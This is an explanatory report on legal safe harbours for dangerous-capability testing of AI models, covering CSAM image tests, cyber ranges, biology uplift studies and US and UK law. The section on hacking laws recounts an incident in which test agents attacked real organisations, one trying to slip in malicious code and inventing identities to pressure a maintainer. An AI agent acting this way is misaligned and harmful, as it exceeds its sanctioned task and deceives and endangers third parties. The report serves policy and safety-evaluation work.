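# Legal safe harbours for dangerous capability testing of AI models

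## What dangerous capability tests involve and where they meet the law

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can produce or do something seriously harmful, such as help make a weapon or break into a computer. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and governments, outside specialists and academics run them too. A few of the tests require the tester to do something the law forbids almost everyone from doing, such as making an illegal image, handling a restricted pathogen or entering a stranger's computer. A safe harbour is any rule or promise that protects a tester from legal consequences if stated conditions are met. Security researchers, pharmacologists and microbiologists have worked under such arrangements for decades, but lawmakers have only begun to write them for AI testing.

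*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes dangerous capabilities that include hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, deception, AI research and acting without human control. According to *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing such capabilities, Shevlane and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating extreme risks in 2023, and Phuong and colleagues turned it into tests of hacking, self-proliferation and self-reasoning in 2024.

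Dangerous capability testers try to find out what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. Ordinary quality testing checks whether a product works in the form customers receive, but these testers remove the model's protections. They often use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, or give the model extra tools. The most worrying error is a false negative, in which testers miss a dangerous ability the model has. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers risk false negatives when they can only type questions and read answers.

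The legal trouble arises because a positive result in a dangerous capability test can mean that the tester now possesses something harmful, or that the model has already done the harmful act. A successful quality test, by contrast, leaves the company with a working product.

Red-teaming, a related term, means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, as an adversary would. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to computer security, where a red team is a group with permission to imitate an attack on an organisation. Much red-teaming looks for faults less serious than dangerous capabilities, such as insults or bad advice, and some dangerous capability tests involve no adversary, only a fixed list of exam questions.

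### Why developers, governments and the public want the tests

Developers use the results to help decide how to release a model and who may use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic kept its existing biological safeguards on Fable, the public version, and gave direct access to the less guarded Mythos only to vetted users. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* in August 2026 because, after internal evaluations of a forthcoming model, Astra, it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability under its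 own risk framework.

Regulators do not want to rely on the seller's test results alone. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on signatory companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, though Charnock and colleagues complain that nobody has specified what that means. Governments also run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that evaluates advanced models, argued in 2024 that state testers can draw on national security expertise that others lack. In a survey covered in Police Professional's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 78 per cent of respondents agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before they release a product.

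### An image test, a network test and a laboratory test

An *image test* asks whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which here includes AI-generated images if the relevant law includes them. The tester enters plain requests, then disguised ones, and checks the output. A thorough tester would also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small set of examples, because offenders do that.

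Prompting a model for child sexual abuse material is a crime in the United States, so developers report either testing "proxy concepts" instead or not testing for it at all, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) found in *Position*. In their own proxy experiment, they trained image models on pictures of blonde people and, separately, on pictures of people in glasses. The models could then draw blondes in glasses without having seen any examples. By analogy, a model that has learned about children from one set of pictures and about pornography from another may be able to combine the two. The experiment supports that general worry, but it does not show whether a given commercial model, with its filters running, would produce the illegal picture.

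A *network test* measures how well an AI agent can hack. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own. The tester builds a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, sets the agent a goal such as finding a protected piece of data, and records how far it gets. The ranges are becoming too easy for models. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range AISI had built.

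A *laboratory test* checks whether a model helps novices do hands-on biology. It is a kind of uplift study, which compares how well people do a hazardous task, or a stand-in for one, with and without an AI model's help. The tester recruits people with little training, gives some of them an AI model and the rest only the internet, and counts how many in each group complete the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this sort. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone through tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, no protocols, and an inventory that mixed useless reagents with the right ones. The stand-in for a dangerous virus was an adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists use as a carrier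 and which causes no known disease. Four of the 77 people with AI models finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models therefore made no detectable difference to the main outcome, although the AI group got further in most of the intermediate steps.

On computer-based biology tasks, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices were about four times as accurate with a model as with the internet alone. The two studies set different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason to run some tests in a physical laboratory. The bench trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

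### Four points at which a test can break the law

A tester can make or hold a forbidden thing, do a forbidden act, pass on forbidden information, or breach a contract or access rule. These four legal problems recur, although the statutes differ by example and country.

The image test is the clearest case of a test involving forbidden material, because an image that would prove the model unsafe is itself illegal. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers accepted that criminal liability for creating and possessing such images stops developers from safety-testing their models. The ban on possession also hinders testers who generate no images. Kale and colleagues note that no standard CSAM dataset exists for evaluation because access to the data is illegal. A laboratory test would face a similar obstacle if its organisers replaced the harmless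 virus with a restricted one.

Hacking laws prohibit access to computer systems without permission. An agent that breaks into the tester's own range intrudes on nobody, but it may go on to attack other people's systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case from July 2026. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and resumed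 most of its evaluation work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It is harder to determine whether a human tester would be criminally liable for conduct like this, because nobody at the institute had told the agents to do it.

Testers can face legal risk from the information they hold or share, even if they have made nothing and broken into nothing. Export-control laws restrict the sharing of some weapons-related know-how with foreigners, and a model's answers may contain some of it. A tester who sends the transcript to a colleague abroad, or prints it in an appendix, could then commit an offence even if asking the question was not one. England and Wales also punish the possession of training materials for creating CSAM (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age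 of AI*), and a red-teamer's file of successful prompts might come close to counting as such material.

Contracts and access rules affect the most people. To use a commercial model, a person accepts terms of service that incorporate a usage policy, which generally bans the requests a tester would want to make. Longpre and colleagues described companies suspending the accounts of good-faith researchers without warning, explanation or appeal, and researchers who feared lawsuits. These consequences are far less serious than prison, but a researcher who loses an account can no longer do the work.

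### Four kinds of tester

The same test can be lawful for one tester and unlawful for another, because they hold different permissions.

A developer testing its own model does not need permission to switch off the filters or ask forbidden questions. OpenAI, for instance, tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests written by human red-teamers. Owning the model removes the contract problem, but the criminal law still applies, so even the largest companies cannot lawfully run the image test.

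A contracted evaluator is an outside organisation that tests by agreement with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. The contract protects the evaluator only as far as its terms provide, and a company cannot waive a criminal statute by contract.

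Government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, are less well placed to test models than they seem. Developers can disable a model's filters for AISI because they treat it as a trusted partner, but they can stop doing so. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

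Suppose AISI and an independent researcher, who has no testing agreement with any developer, ask the same model the same hacking questions with its filters out of action. AISI has the developer's consent, but the researcher has had to trick the filters, in breach of the usage policy, and may lose their account for doing so. A researcher using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no account to lose, but the law on forbidden images and pathogens still applies.

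The legal limits are different for the image test. According to Kale and colleagues, whose account mainly covers the United States, police may generate CSAM to assess a model. Reporting hotlines, which receive the public's reports of such material, may hold it but not generate it. Developers may do neither, with narrow exceptions for holding and training. The people with the legal power to run the test may therefore lack the money or technical skill to do so. Mai and colleagues found no testing exemption in US law. The British exemption, which would let ministers approve named organisations, was not yet in operation in November 2026.

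### Most testing is lawful

The law blocks only a narrow range of tests. In 2024, a national red-teaming exercise in the United States enrolled 457 members of the public, who tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as open to any adult resident. Nobody needs a safe harbour for such tests when the company has submitted its model for them.

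A lot of higher-stakes testing also goes ahead. In 2026 AISI published tests of hacking, of sabotage and of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a published paper. It also published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) treats hacking tests with safeguards reduced or disabled as work that an organisation's senior leaders can authorise and manage. There is also a regular way to get access to less guarded models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came with an invitation for organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

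Much of this testing is possible because testers can use stand-ins. A network tester who stays inside a cyber range gives up some realism, and a laboratory tester who uses a harmless virus has to argue that skill with it would carry over to a dangerous one, but both still measure something close to what they set out to measure. Image testers are worse off, because a proxy such as blondes in glasses is very different from child sexual abuse material. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes what most companies had been left with as "indirect and imperfect methods".

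## Exemption, defence, licence, registration and promise: the kinds of legal permission

Lawyers and campaigners use "safe harbour" for at least seven legal devices, which protect a tester to very different degrees. Under some, her testing is not a crime, but under others it is, and she depends on a jury, a prosecutor or a company to let her off.

### Seven devices

An exemption takes conduct outside a prohibition, so it is not an offence. A defence leaves the conduct inside the prohibition but allows the person to escape conviction, often only by proving something in court. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains both, in provisions that are not yet in force. These make it a crime to make, possess or supply a program adapted for creating CSAM. An internet provider that only transmits such a program for a user "does not commit an offence". Staff of Ofcom, the communications regulator,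 who possess one for their online-safety work have only "a defence for a person charged", which they must prove. Police are unlikely to act against Ofcom staff, but the law protects them less than it protects the internet provider.

A licence is permission that an official gives in advance to a named person for stated work. Registration is an entry on an official register, and it involves vetting and inspection. A site and its staff must obtain it before they hold listed materials. In the US, researchers need a licence to study Schedule I drugs, the most restricted class. (The term in US drug law is "registration", but the permission works largely as a licence.) American laboratories need registration to hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the federal government lists as dangerous. A licence or registration has legal effect only if a statute gives it one, usually by making it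 the condition of an exemption or a defence. Section 111 of the British Act, for example, allows ministers to create a defence for testers they have authorised beforehand.

A charging policy is a prosecutor's published statement of which cases they will not bring. It does not change the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act policy, which covers hacking cases, ends with a warning that nobody may rely on it to create an enforceable right.

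Statutory immunity from suit is a rule in legislation that protects certain people from liability in lawsuits. Some immunities also cover criminal charges. Under the U.S. Code's *Burden of proof; liabilities* (2023), authorised officers who are lawfully enforcing the drug laws face "no civil or criminal liability" under the drug statute, so an undercover agent can buy heroin. In 2015, Congress gave organisations that share cybersecurity information broad protection from liability, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

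A private promise not to sue is a company's commitment not to take legal action against testers who follow its rules. The company gives up only its own claims. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the promises Meta and Anthropic made to security researchers gave each company "final and sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith.

Official reassurance that a law does not apply is a separate category. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed such a statement from the US Copyright Office about common red-teaming techniques, but pointed out that it was not an exemption. The statement helps a tester argue that she did not break that law, but if her method differs from those the office considered, she has no exemption to rely on.

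### Five questions to ask of any safe harbour

The kinds of legal permission differ in whether the tester learns before or after the act that she is protected, who decides whether she qualifies, and whom that decision binds. They also differ in who has to prove what, and in whether the protection attaches to a person, a place, a purpose or a kind of conduct. The table shows the usual position for each kind, though a particular statute can depart from it.

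| Device | Before or after the act | Who decides | Whom it binds | Burden of proof | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Before, if the wording is clear | Legislature; a court in a dispute | Prosecutors, and claimants who rely on the same prohibition | Varies; often the prosecution, once the tester offers some evidence | Conduct, sometimes purpose |
| Defence | After | Judge or jury | The court trying that charge | Often the tester | Purpose or conduct |
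| Licence | Before | Official | Whoever enforces the law the licence covers | Tester shows the licence; the rest varies | Person and stated work |
| Registration | Before | Agency, after vetting | Whoever enforces the law the register covers | Site shows its entry; the rest varies | Place and staff |
| Charging policy | After | Prosecutor | No court; it guides that prosecutor's own staff | None formally; the tester has to persuade | Conduct and purpose |
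| Statutory immunity | After, under a rule set before | Court | Claimants, sometimes prosecutors | Usually the person claiming it | Role or conduct |
| Promise not to sue | After, under terms set before | Company | That company | In practice the tester | Conduct under the company's rules |

The column on whom a permission binds matters because a permission in one jurisdiction may not protect a tester in another. American states have their own criminal laws and prosecutors, and a federal permission does not displace those laws unless Congress has provided for that. Foreign courts also apply their own law, and the British testing defence can cover only listed offences under UK law, so it could not help a tester indicted in the United States.

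"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court. Mondaq's *Ruan v. United States Reinforces Importance of Mens Rea* explains that the accused carries both for what American lawyers call an affirmative defence.

The U.S. Supreme Court split these burdens between the defendant and the prosecution in *Xiulu Ruan v. United States* (2022). Two doctors had been convicted of prescribing drugs outside their authority and sentenced to prison, one for more than 20 years and the other for 25. The drug statute bans distribution "except as authorized", and a person who claims an exception has to produce evidence of it. The court held that once a doctor does so, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorised or intended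 it to be. It sent both cases back to the lower courts. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with that outcome but objected that the majority had invented a "new hybrid", part offence and part defence, where Congress had written an ordinary affirmative defence.

*Ruan* helps anyone who holds a federal licence with vague limits, but its reach is uncertain because the court relied on the wording of one statute, the severity of its penalties and the vagueness of the rule on prescribing. States can also divide the burdens differently. The Iowa Legislature's *Burden of proof* section for drug cases requires anyone claiming an exemption to prove they are entitled to it.

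### When a good motive matters

Criminal lawyers distinguish intent, which is what a person knew or meant to do, from motive, which is why they did it. A good motive negates an offence only when the offence's definition includes a bad purpose. For example, a tester who enters a computer without meaning to defraud anyone has not committed the crime of entering with intent to defraud, though she may have committed a simpler offence of entering without permission.

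Most possession offences require only knowledge. The clearest illustration is the Fourth Circuit's decision in *United States of America v. Lawrence Charles Matthews* (2000), which involved an award-winning radio journalist. Matthews had broadcast a 1995 series on online child pornography and had told the FBI what he found. The next year he continued investigating as a freelancer, and the FBI documented about 160 illegal photographs that he had sent or received. He said traffickers would not talk to him unless he sent them images. The judges assumed his account was true and still upheld his conviction. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" sent or received such material, so it was enough that he knew what the pictures showed. Matthews went to prison to serve an 18-month sentence, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

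The Fourth Circuit drew on its earlier decision about a small-town mayor who had sold crack cocaine. The mayor said he was running an undercover investigation into theft and drug use at a convenience store. His reason made no difference either, because he knew he was selling crack.

The mayor and the two doctors faced charges under the same section of drug law. The mayor relied on his purpose alone, whereas the doctors held licences and disputed their limits. Under *Ruan*, a defendant who holds a permission can defeat the charge if he honestly mistook its limits, but not if he only honestly believed that his work deserved permission. This is a strong reason to get some formal authorisation, even a vague one, before a test begins.

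American judges have disagreed about whether research can justify possessing child pornography. In 1996 a federal trial court in New York was willing to let a defendant argue that he had possessed it for research as a psychiatrist, and a court in Washington state had earlier allowed an academic a similar argument. The Fourth Circuit considered the New York decision and disagreed with it. Neither trial court's view binds other courts, so a tester would be unwise to rely on them. However, the reasoning in *Matthews* relies heavily on the harm to the real children in the photographs, so it is a less direct guide to images generated by a model.

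In England, whether a tester has a defence can depend on which charge the prosecutor picks. A person accused of possessing or distributing an indecent photograph of a child may argue that she had a "legitimate reason". That defence is not available for making one, although there is a narrower defence for work to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The courts read "making" very widely. According to Crown Prosecution Service guidance, it can include opening an email attachment, storing a file in a directory or receiving an unsolicited image on social media, and it will often be the appropriate charge. A tester who saves such an image from a model's output has therefore "made" it as well as possessed it, and a legitimate reason is a defence only to the possession charge.

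### Why good faith is hard to define and prove

Many safe harbours protect people who act "in good faith", which has at least two meanings. The subjective reading requires that the tester honestly believed her conduct was proper. The objective reading also requires that a reasonable professional could have believed it. The trial judges in *Ruan* gave their juries largely objective tests, based on generally accepted medical practice. The government asked the Supreme Court for a similar standard, an "objectively reasonable good-faith effort", because it feared that bad doctors would defend themselves by claiming eccentric views of their own authority. The majority refused because the statute contained no such words. It added that the more unreasonable a claimed belief is, the less likely a jury is to accept that the defendant held it.

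An objective test would be hard to apply to AI testers. A jury can measure a doctor against medicine's settled standards, but there is much less agreement about how a careful person tests an image model for CSAM. A subjective test gives more protection to honest testers, but also to people who lie convincingly.

Drafters can try to define "good faith", with mixed results. The U.S. Department of Justice policy on hacking describes good-faith research as access "solely for purposes of good-faith testing", among other conditions, which is partly circular. The word "solely" is also a problem because researchers usually also want to publish, earn a fee or beat a rival laboratory, and a strict reader could hold any of these motives against them.

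Proving a legitimate purpose is a separate difficulty. When FBI agents searched Matthews's home, they found working papers on other subjects but none on child pornography. He said he had given seven or eight pages of notes to a former lawyer, but he could not produce them. At sentencing, where his motive could have reduced his term, the judge found that he had not shown a purely journalistic purpose. The same problem arose in an English appeal published by The National Archives. A woman said she had forwarded an illegal video to warn others about it. Prosecutors answered that she had sent it to three people without a warning message and had never told the police.

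The obvious remedy is a written plan, dated before the test and filed with someone else. This would have helped Matthews at sentencing but would not have prevented his conviction. A plan is also easy to fake, which is one reason legislators distrust defences based on purpose. In the 1980s, Congress considered but did not adopt a defence for child pornography with serious scientific or literary value. A Justice Department official called the proposal "practically an invitation to distribute child pornography in a conviction-proof medium", and a postal investigator testified that the collectors his service had caught included teachers, psychologists and journalists.

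### One tester with one illegal image

Suppose an honest tester in the United States asks an image model for CSAM to see whether its filters work. The filters fail, leaving an illegal image on her laptop, and the police find out. What happens next depends on which kind of legal permission protects her. To compare them, assume in turn that lawmakers had created each kind for this offence.

Without any form of legal permission, police can arrest the tester, prosecutors can charge her and a court can convict her, though her motive might shorten the sentence. Federal law has a defence for someone who possessed fewer than three images and, promptly and in good faith, destroyed them or reported them to the police. That defence would not apply to a charge of producing the image, and a tester who keeps her results as evidence has not destroyed them. Victims can also sue for damages, according to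 PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2252A*.

An *exemption* puts her in the best position. Police might still arrest her before they know the facts, but once they do, they have no offence to charge. A lawsuit that depends on the offence also fails, although someone whose face appears in the image could try another kind of claim, such as invasion of privacy. If she strays outside the exemption, perhaps by keeping the image after the study has ended, it no longer protects her.

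If she has a *defence*, police can still lawfully arrest her and prosecutors can charge her. A prosecutor may drop the case if her defence is obvious. Otherwise she goes to trial and, under most such provisions, has to prove her purpose to a jury. She may well win, but by then she could have lost her job, her equipment and her savings.

A *licence* gives a tester a document to show investigators, and in most cases that will end the matter. She could still be prosecuted if she tested a model that the licence does not name. If the courts followed *Ruan*, prosecutors would have to prove she knew she had exceeded the licence, so she would not be convicted for honestly misreading it. She might still face a lesser penalty for breaking a condition. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* keeps open the option of fining authorised testers who do so.

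Under *registration*, she is as safe as a licence holder if the laptop is in the registered laboratory and she is on the approved staff list. She loses that protection if she has taken the laptop home to finish her report, because the file is then outside the protected site, and her employer may be in trouble too.

Under a *charging policy*, she is still guilty in law. Police can arrest her, but federal prosecutors who follow their own policy should decline the case. If they charge her anyway, she cannot ask a judge to enforce the policy. A state prosecutor can ignore it, and a later administration can withdraw it. Private parties can also still sue her. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes this limit in the hacking policy.

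*Statutory immunity from suit*, by contrast, prevents a person depicted in the image from recovering damages from her, but she can still go to prison unless the immunity extends to crimes.

A *promise not to sue* gives a researcher the least protection. The model's developer agrees not to take her to court for breaking its terms, but the police, the prosecutor and any victim can still act. The promise may not even cover her, because the version Longpre and colleagues proposed excludes research that is already illegal.

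If she then emails the image to a co-author in another country, she has distributed it as well as made it, and an exemption or licence that covers only making and holding does not protect her for sending it. Her co-author has received it in a country where her American permission may have no legal effect.

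## Forbidden images: why US law blocks tests for child sexual abuse material

US federal law makes it a crime to create, possess or send child sexual abuse images, and trying to obtain them can also be a crime. Congress has not written an exception for image tests, so these laws can apply to a tester who only wanted to know whether a model's filters worked.

### From the prompt to the saved file

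Section 2252A of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who knowingly receives, distributes or possesses "child pornography", which is still the statutory term. *William Dahl v. United States of America* (Selig, 2026) quotes the oldest part of the definition in Section 2256, which covers a picture if its production "involves the use of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct". The definition also covers a picture altered so that an identifiable child appears to be doing this, and a computer-generated picture that an ordinary viewer could not tell from one of a real child. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, pointed out in Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* that altering pictures of identifiable children in this way has been a federal crime for 30 years.

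Section 1466A covers most of the remaining material. It applies to "a visual depiction of any kind" that is obscene and shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor does not exist. In *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review a man's conviction under this section for a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer.

A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. According to an article in Lawfare, sexually explicit images of children meet this test with only narrow exceptions. Because the test is about the work itself, it is hard to see what scientific value a tester's image has once she has recorded that the model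 produced it, even if she made it for research.

Both sections also punish attempts. A tester who asks a model for CSAM has taken a deliberate step towards an illegal image, even if the model refuses. She could argue that she never intended the crime because she hoped the filters would block her request. A prosecutor would answer that someone who rewrites a request until it gets past the filters wants the image.

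If the model complies, she has produced an image, which is a crime under section 1466A if the image is obscene. She also possesses it, which can be a crime under both sections. If the model runs on someone else's servers, she may have received it too. Her research purpose is not a defence, just as it was not for the journalist Lawrence Matthews, because the statutes require only that she acted "knowingly". Her written test plan would help prove that she knew what she was asking for.

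Section 2252A gives some defendants a defence if they can prove that no real child was used to make the image. The defence does not cover images of identifiable children or charges under section 1466A. It could also be difficult to prove, since the models that generate such images have commonly been trained on real abuse imagery, according to *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025).

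The defence for people who promptly destroy or report fewer than three images is even less useful to a tester. It suits someone who comes across a picture by accident, but a systematic test involves hundreds or thousands of requests. If a model produced an illegal image in response to 1 per cent of 1,000 requests, the tester would have ten images.

A company whose test produces CSAM must also report it. Section 2258A requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a paper by the industry group Technology Coalition, accepts that this duty covers illegal material from a company's own tests. The company must therefore send the authorities evidence of what its employee made, and reporting the material does not excuse making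 it. The coalition has written a standard form that identifies an image as the product of a test with no typical suspect or victim. The form should stop police from wasting time on the report, but prosecutors could still bring charges.

Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) describes a bill that would allow civil penalties of $50,000 to $250,000 for a provider that knowingly omits from its report that an image is AI-generated, if that information is reasonably available.

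### Why the right to keep images at home does not help a company

The First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not all of it (Pfefferkorn, 2024, *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*). The most relevant protection here comes from *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, and Georgia had convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court ruled that a state may regulate obscenity but may not punish someone merely for having it in his own home.

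The court later refused to extend that right to sexual pictures of real children. In 1982 it ruled that the First Amendment does not protect such pictures, whether or not they are obscene, and in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it allowed states to ban possessing them even at home. It reasoned mainly that the bans protect the children in the pictures and shrink a market that leads to the abuse of others.

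Congress then also banned images that only appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It rejected the government's arguments that virtual images help abusers groom children, encourage offenders, sustain the market for real abuse images, and make real cases harder to prosecute. On the market argument, it reasoned that few producers would risk prison by abusing real children if computer-made pictures would do. Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which is limited to obscene material.

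In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), a federal appeals court had to apply these decisions to generative AI. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg used the image model Stable Diffusion to make realistic pictures of children in sexual situations and sent some to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

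On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the judges' reasoning in full. The government had conceded that the pictures showed no actual child, so *Osborne* did not apply. *Stanley* applied because it depended on where the material was, not on what it showed. In 2002 the Supreme Court had already rejected the government's reasons for punishing possession. The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a decision that predates modern image models, but said they had to follow it.

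Judge Lee, who wrote the court's opinion, added a concurrence that Judge Kolar joined. He asked the Supreme Court for guidance and recalled that two justices had warned in 2002 that technology might one day make real abuse images impossible to identify. He also raised an argument the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major training dataset, so demand for AI-generated pictures might increase demand for real ones to train on. The concern for real victims that decided *Osborne* would then apply, but Lee thought the record in this case contained too little evidence to settle the question.

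The Supreme Court may yet take up the issue. *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicted that the case would probably reach it. On 10 November, Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) was still urging the justices to clarify the law. The government normally has 90 days to ask for review. That period ended on 23 November, although the Court can extend it and a request for rehearing would delay its start. No news of a petition had emerged by early December.

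Even if the ruling stands, it gives companies almost no protection. An image test produces new images, and production is still a crime. Anderegg still faces trial for making the pictures, although the government cannot punish him for keeping them. *Stanley* also protects the home, whereas companies work in offices and data centres. The right does not include moving obscene material across state lines, so it probably would not cover an image sent from a server to an employee's laptop. It also would not cover a picture that turned out to show a real child, which a tester cannot rule out before seeing the output. A researcher in Wisconsin who runs an open-weight model at home could perhaps keep her results, but prosecutors could still charge her with making them.

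### How companies test without making the images

Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that legal risk was holding back red-teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025, including police officers, academics, NCMEC staff and victims. Only eight worked for online platforms, a group that included AI companies. The researchers found most interviewees through existing contacts or public contact details, and could not get interviews with firms that sell red-teaming. The study is good evidence that some companies limit this testing for legal reasons, but weaker evidence of how many do, and it does not measure how many unsafe models better testing would have caught.

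*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes the same problem at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, said Thorn would do more red-teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of its own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to hold CSAM. Yet in 2024 several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, promised to follow safety principles drawn up by Thorn. Those principles include red-teaming for CSAM, which the companies cannot lawfully carry out in full.

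Companies therefore use substitutes, such as testing the component concepts separately. The tester checks whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw nude adults, and infers that a model with both abilities could combine them. Removing one of the concepts from the training data may not prevent this. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in preliminary results, a model could still draw a child wearing glasses after its makers had filtered out about 94 per cent of the training data for a concept such as children.

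Component tests also flag too many models. A general-purpose image model that could not draw children would be of little use, so many models will have both abilities. A company cannot learn from the result whether its filters would stop the combination, how often they would fail or how realistic the images would be.

A text-only test checks the software that screens prompts. The tester disconnects the image generator, sends a disguised request and records whether the software blocks it. Since no picture can result, the risk of a charge for production or attempt is much lower. But the test works only if the tester writes requests like those of offenders. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues warn in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that red-teamers' prompts may not reflect how offenders behave. The test also doesn't show what the model would have drawn if the request had got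 through.

A classifier is software that inspects a finished image and flags it if it looks illegal. Companies can test one on lawful pictures or ask an organisation that is allowed to hold CSAM to test it for them. Most organisations have no access to real examples, so they have trouble building an accurate classifier or measuring how many illegal images it would miss. A classifier could inspect the results of a live test so that employees do not have to see them, but the model would still have made the images.

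Kale and colleagues want researchers to develop "image-free auditing", which would look inside a model for the ability to produce CSAM, without asking it for an image. This work has barely begun. They say nobody has explored using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, for this purpose. Existing techniques for finding CSAM in a model's training data rely on prompts that break US law.

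Fine-tuning is an even bigger gap in testing, because testers cannot lawfully train open-weight models on abuse images as offenders do. Developers want to build models that resist such training, but many methods for doing so involve training on the forbidden task.

### The Grok episode and proposals for a safe harbour

On Christmas Eve 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, could now edit images and videos. Users asked it to strip photographs of women and children down to bikinis or less, and it often complied. Pfefferkorn's *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026) discussed the episode in the *New York Times* on 12 January. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Members of Congress demanded an explanation from Musk (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026, *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit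 Images*). Three teenagers from Tennessee later sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

Pfefferkorn argued that AI companies should test their models rigorously for illegal sexual content, but that current law neither protects well-meaning testers nor properly distinguishes them from malicious users. According to a summary by Newser, she called on Congress to hold immediate hearings and create a legal safe harbour. She compared AI testers to security researchers, whom the Justice Department protected only in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries.

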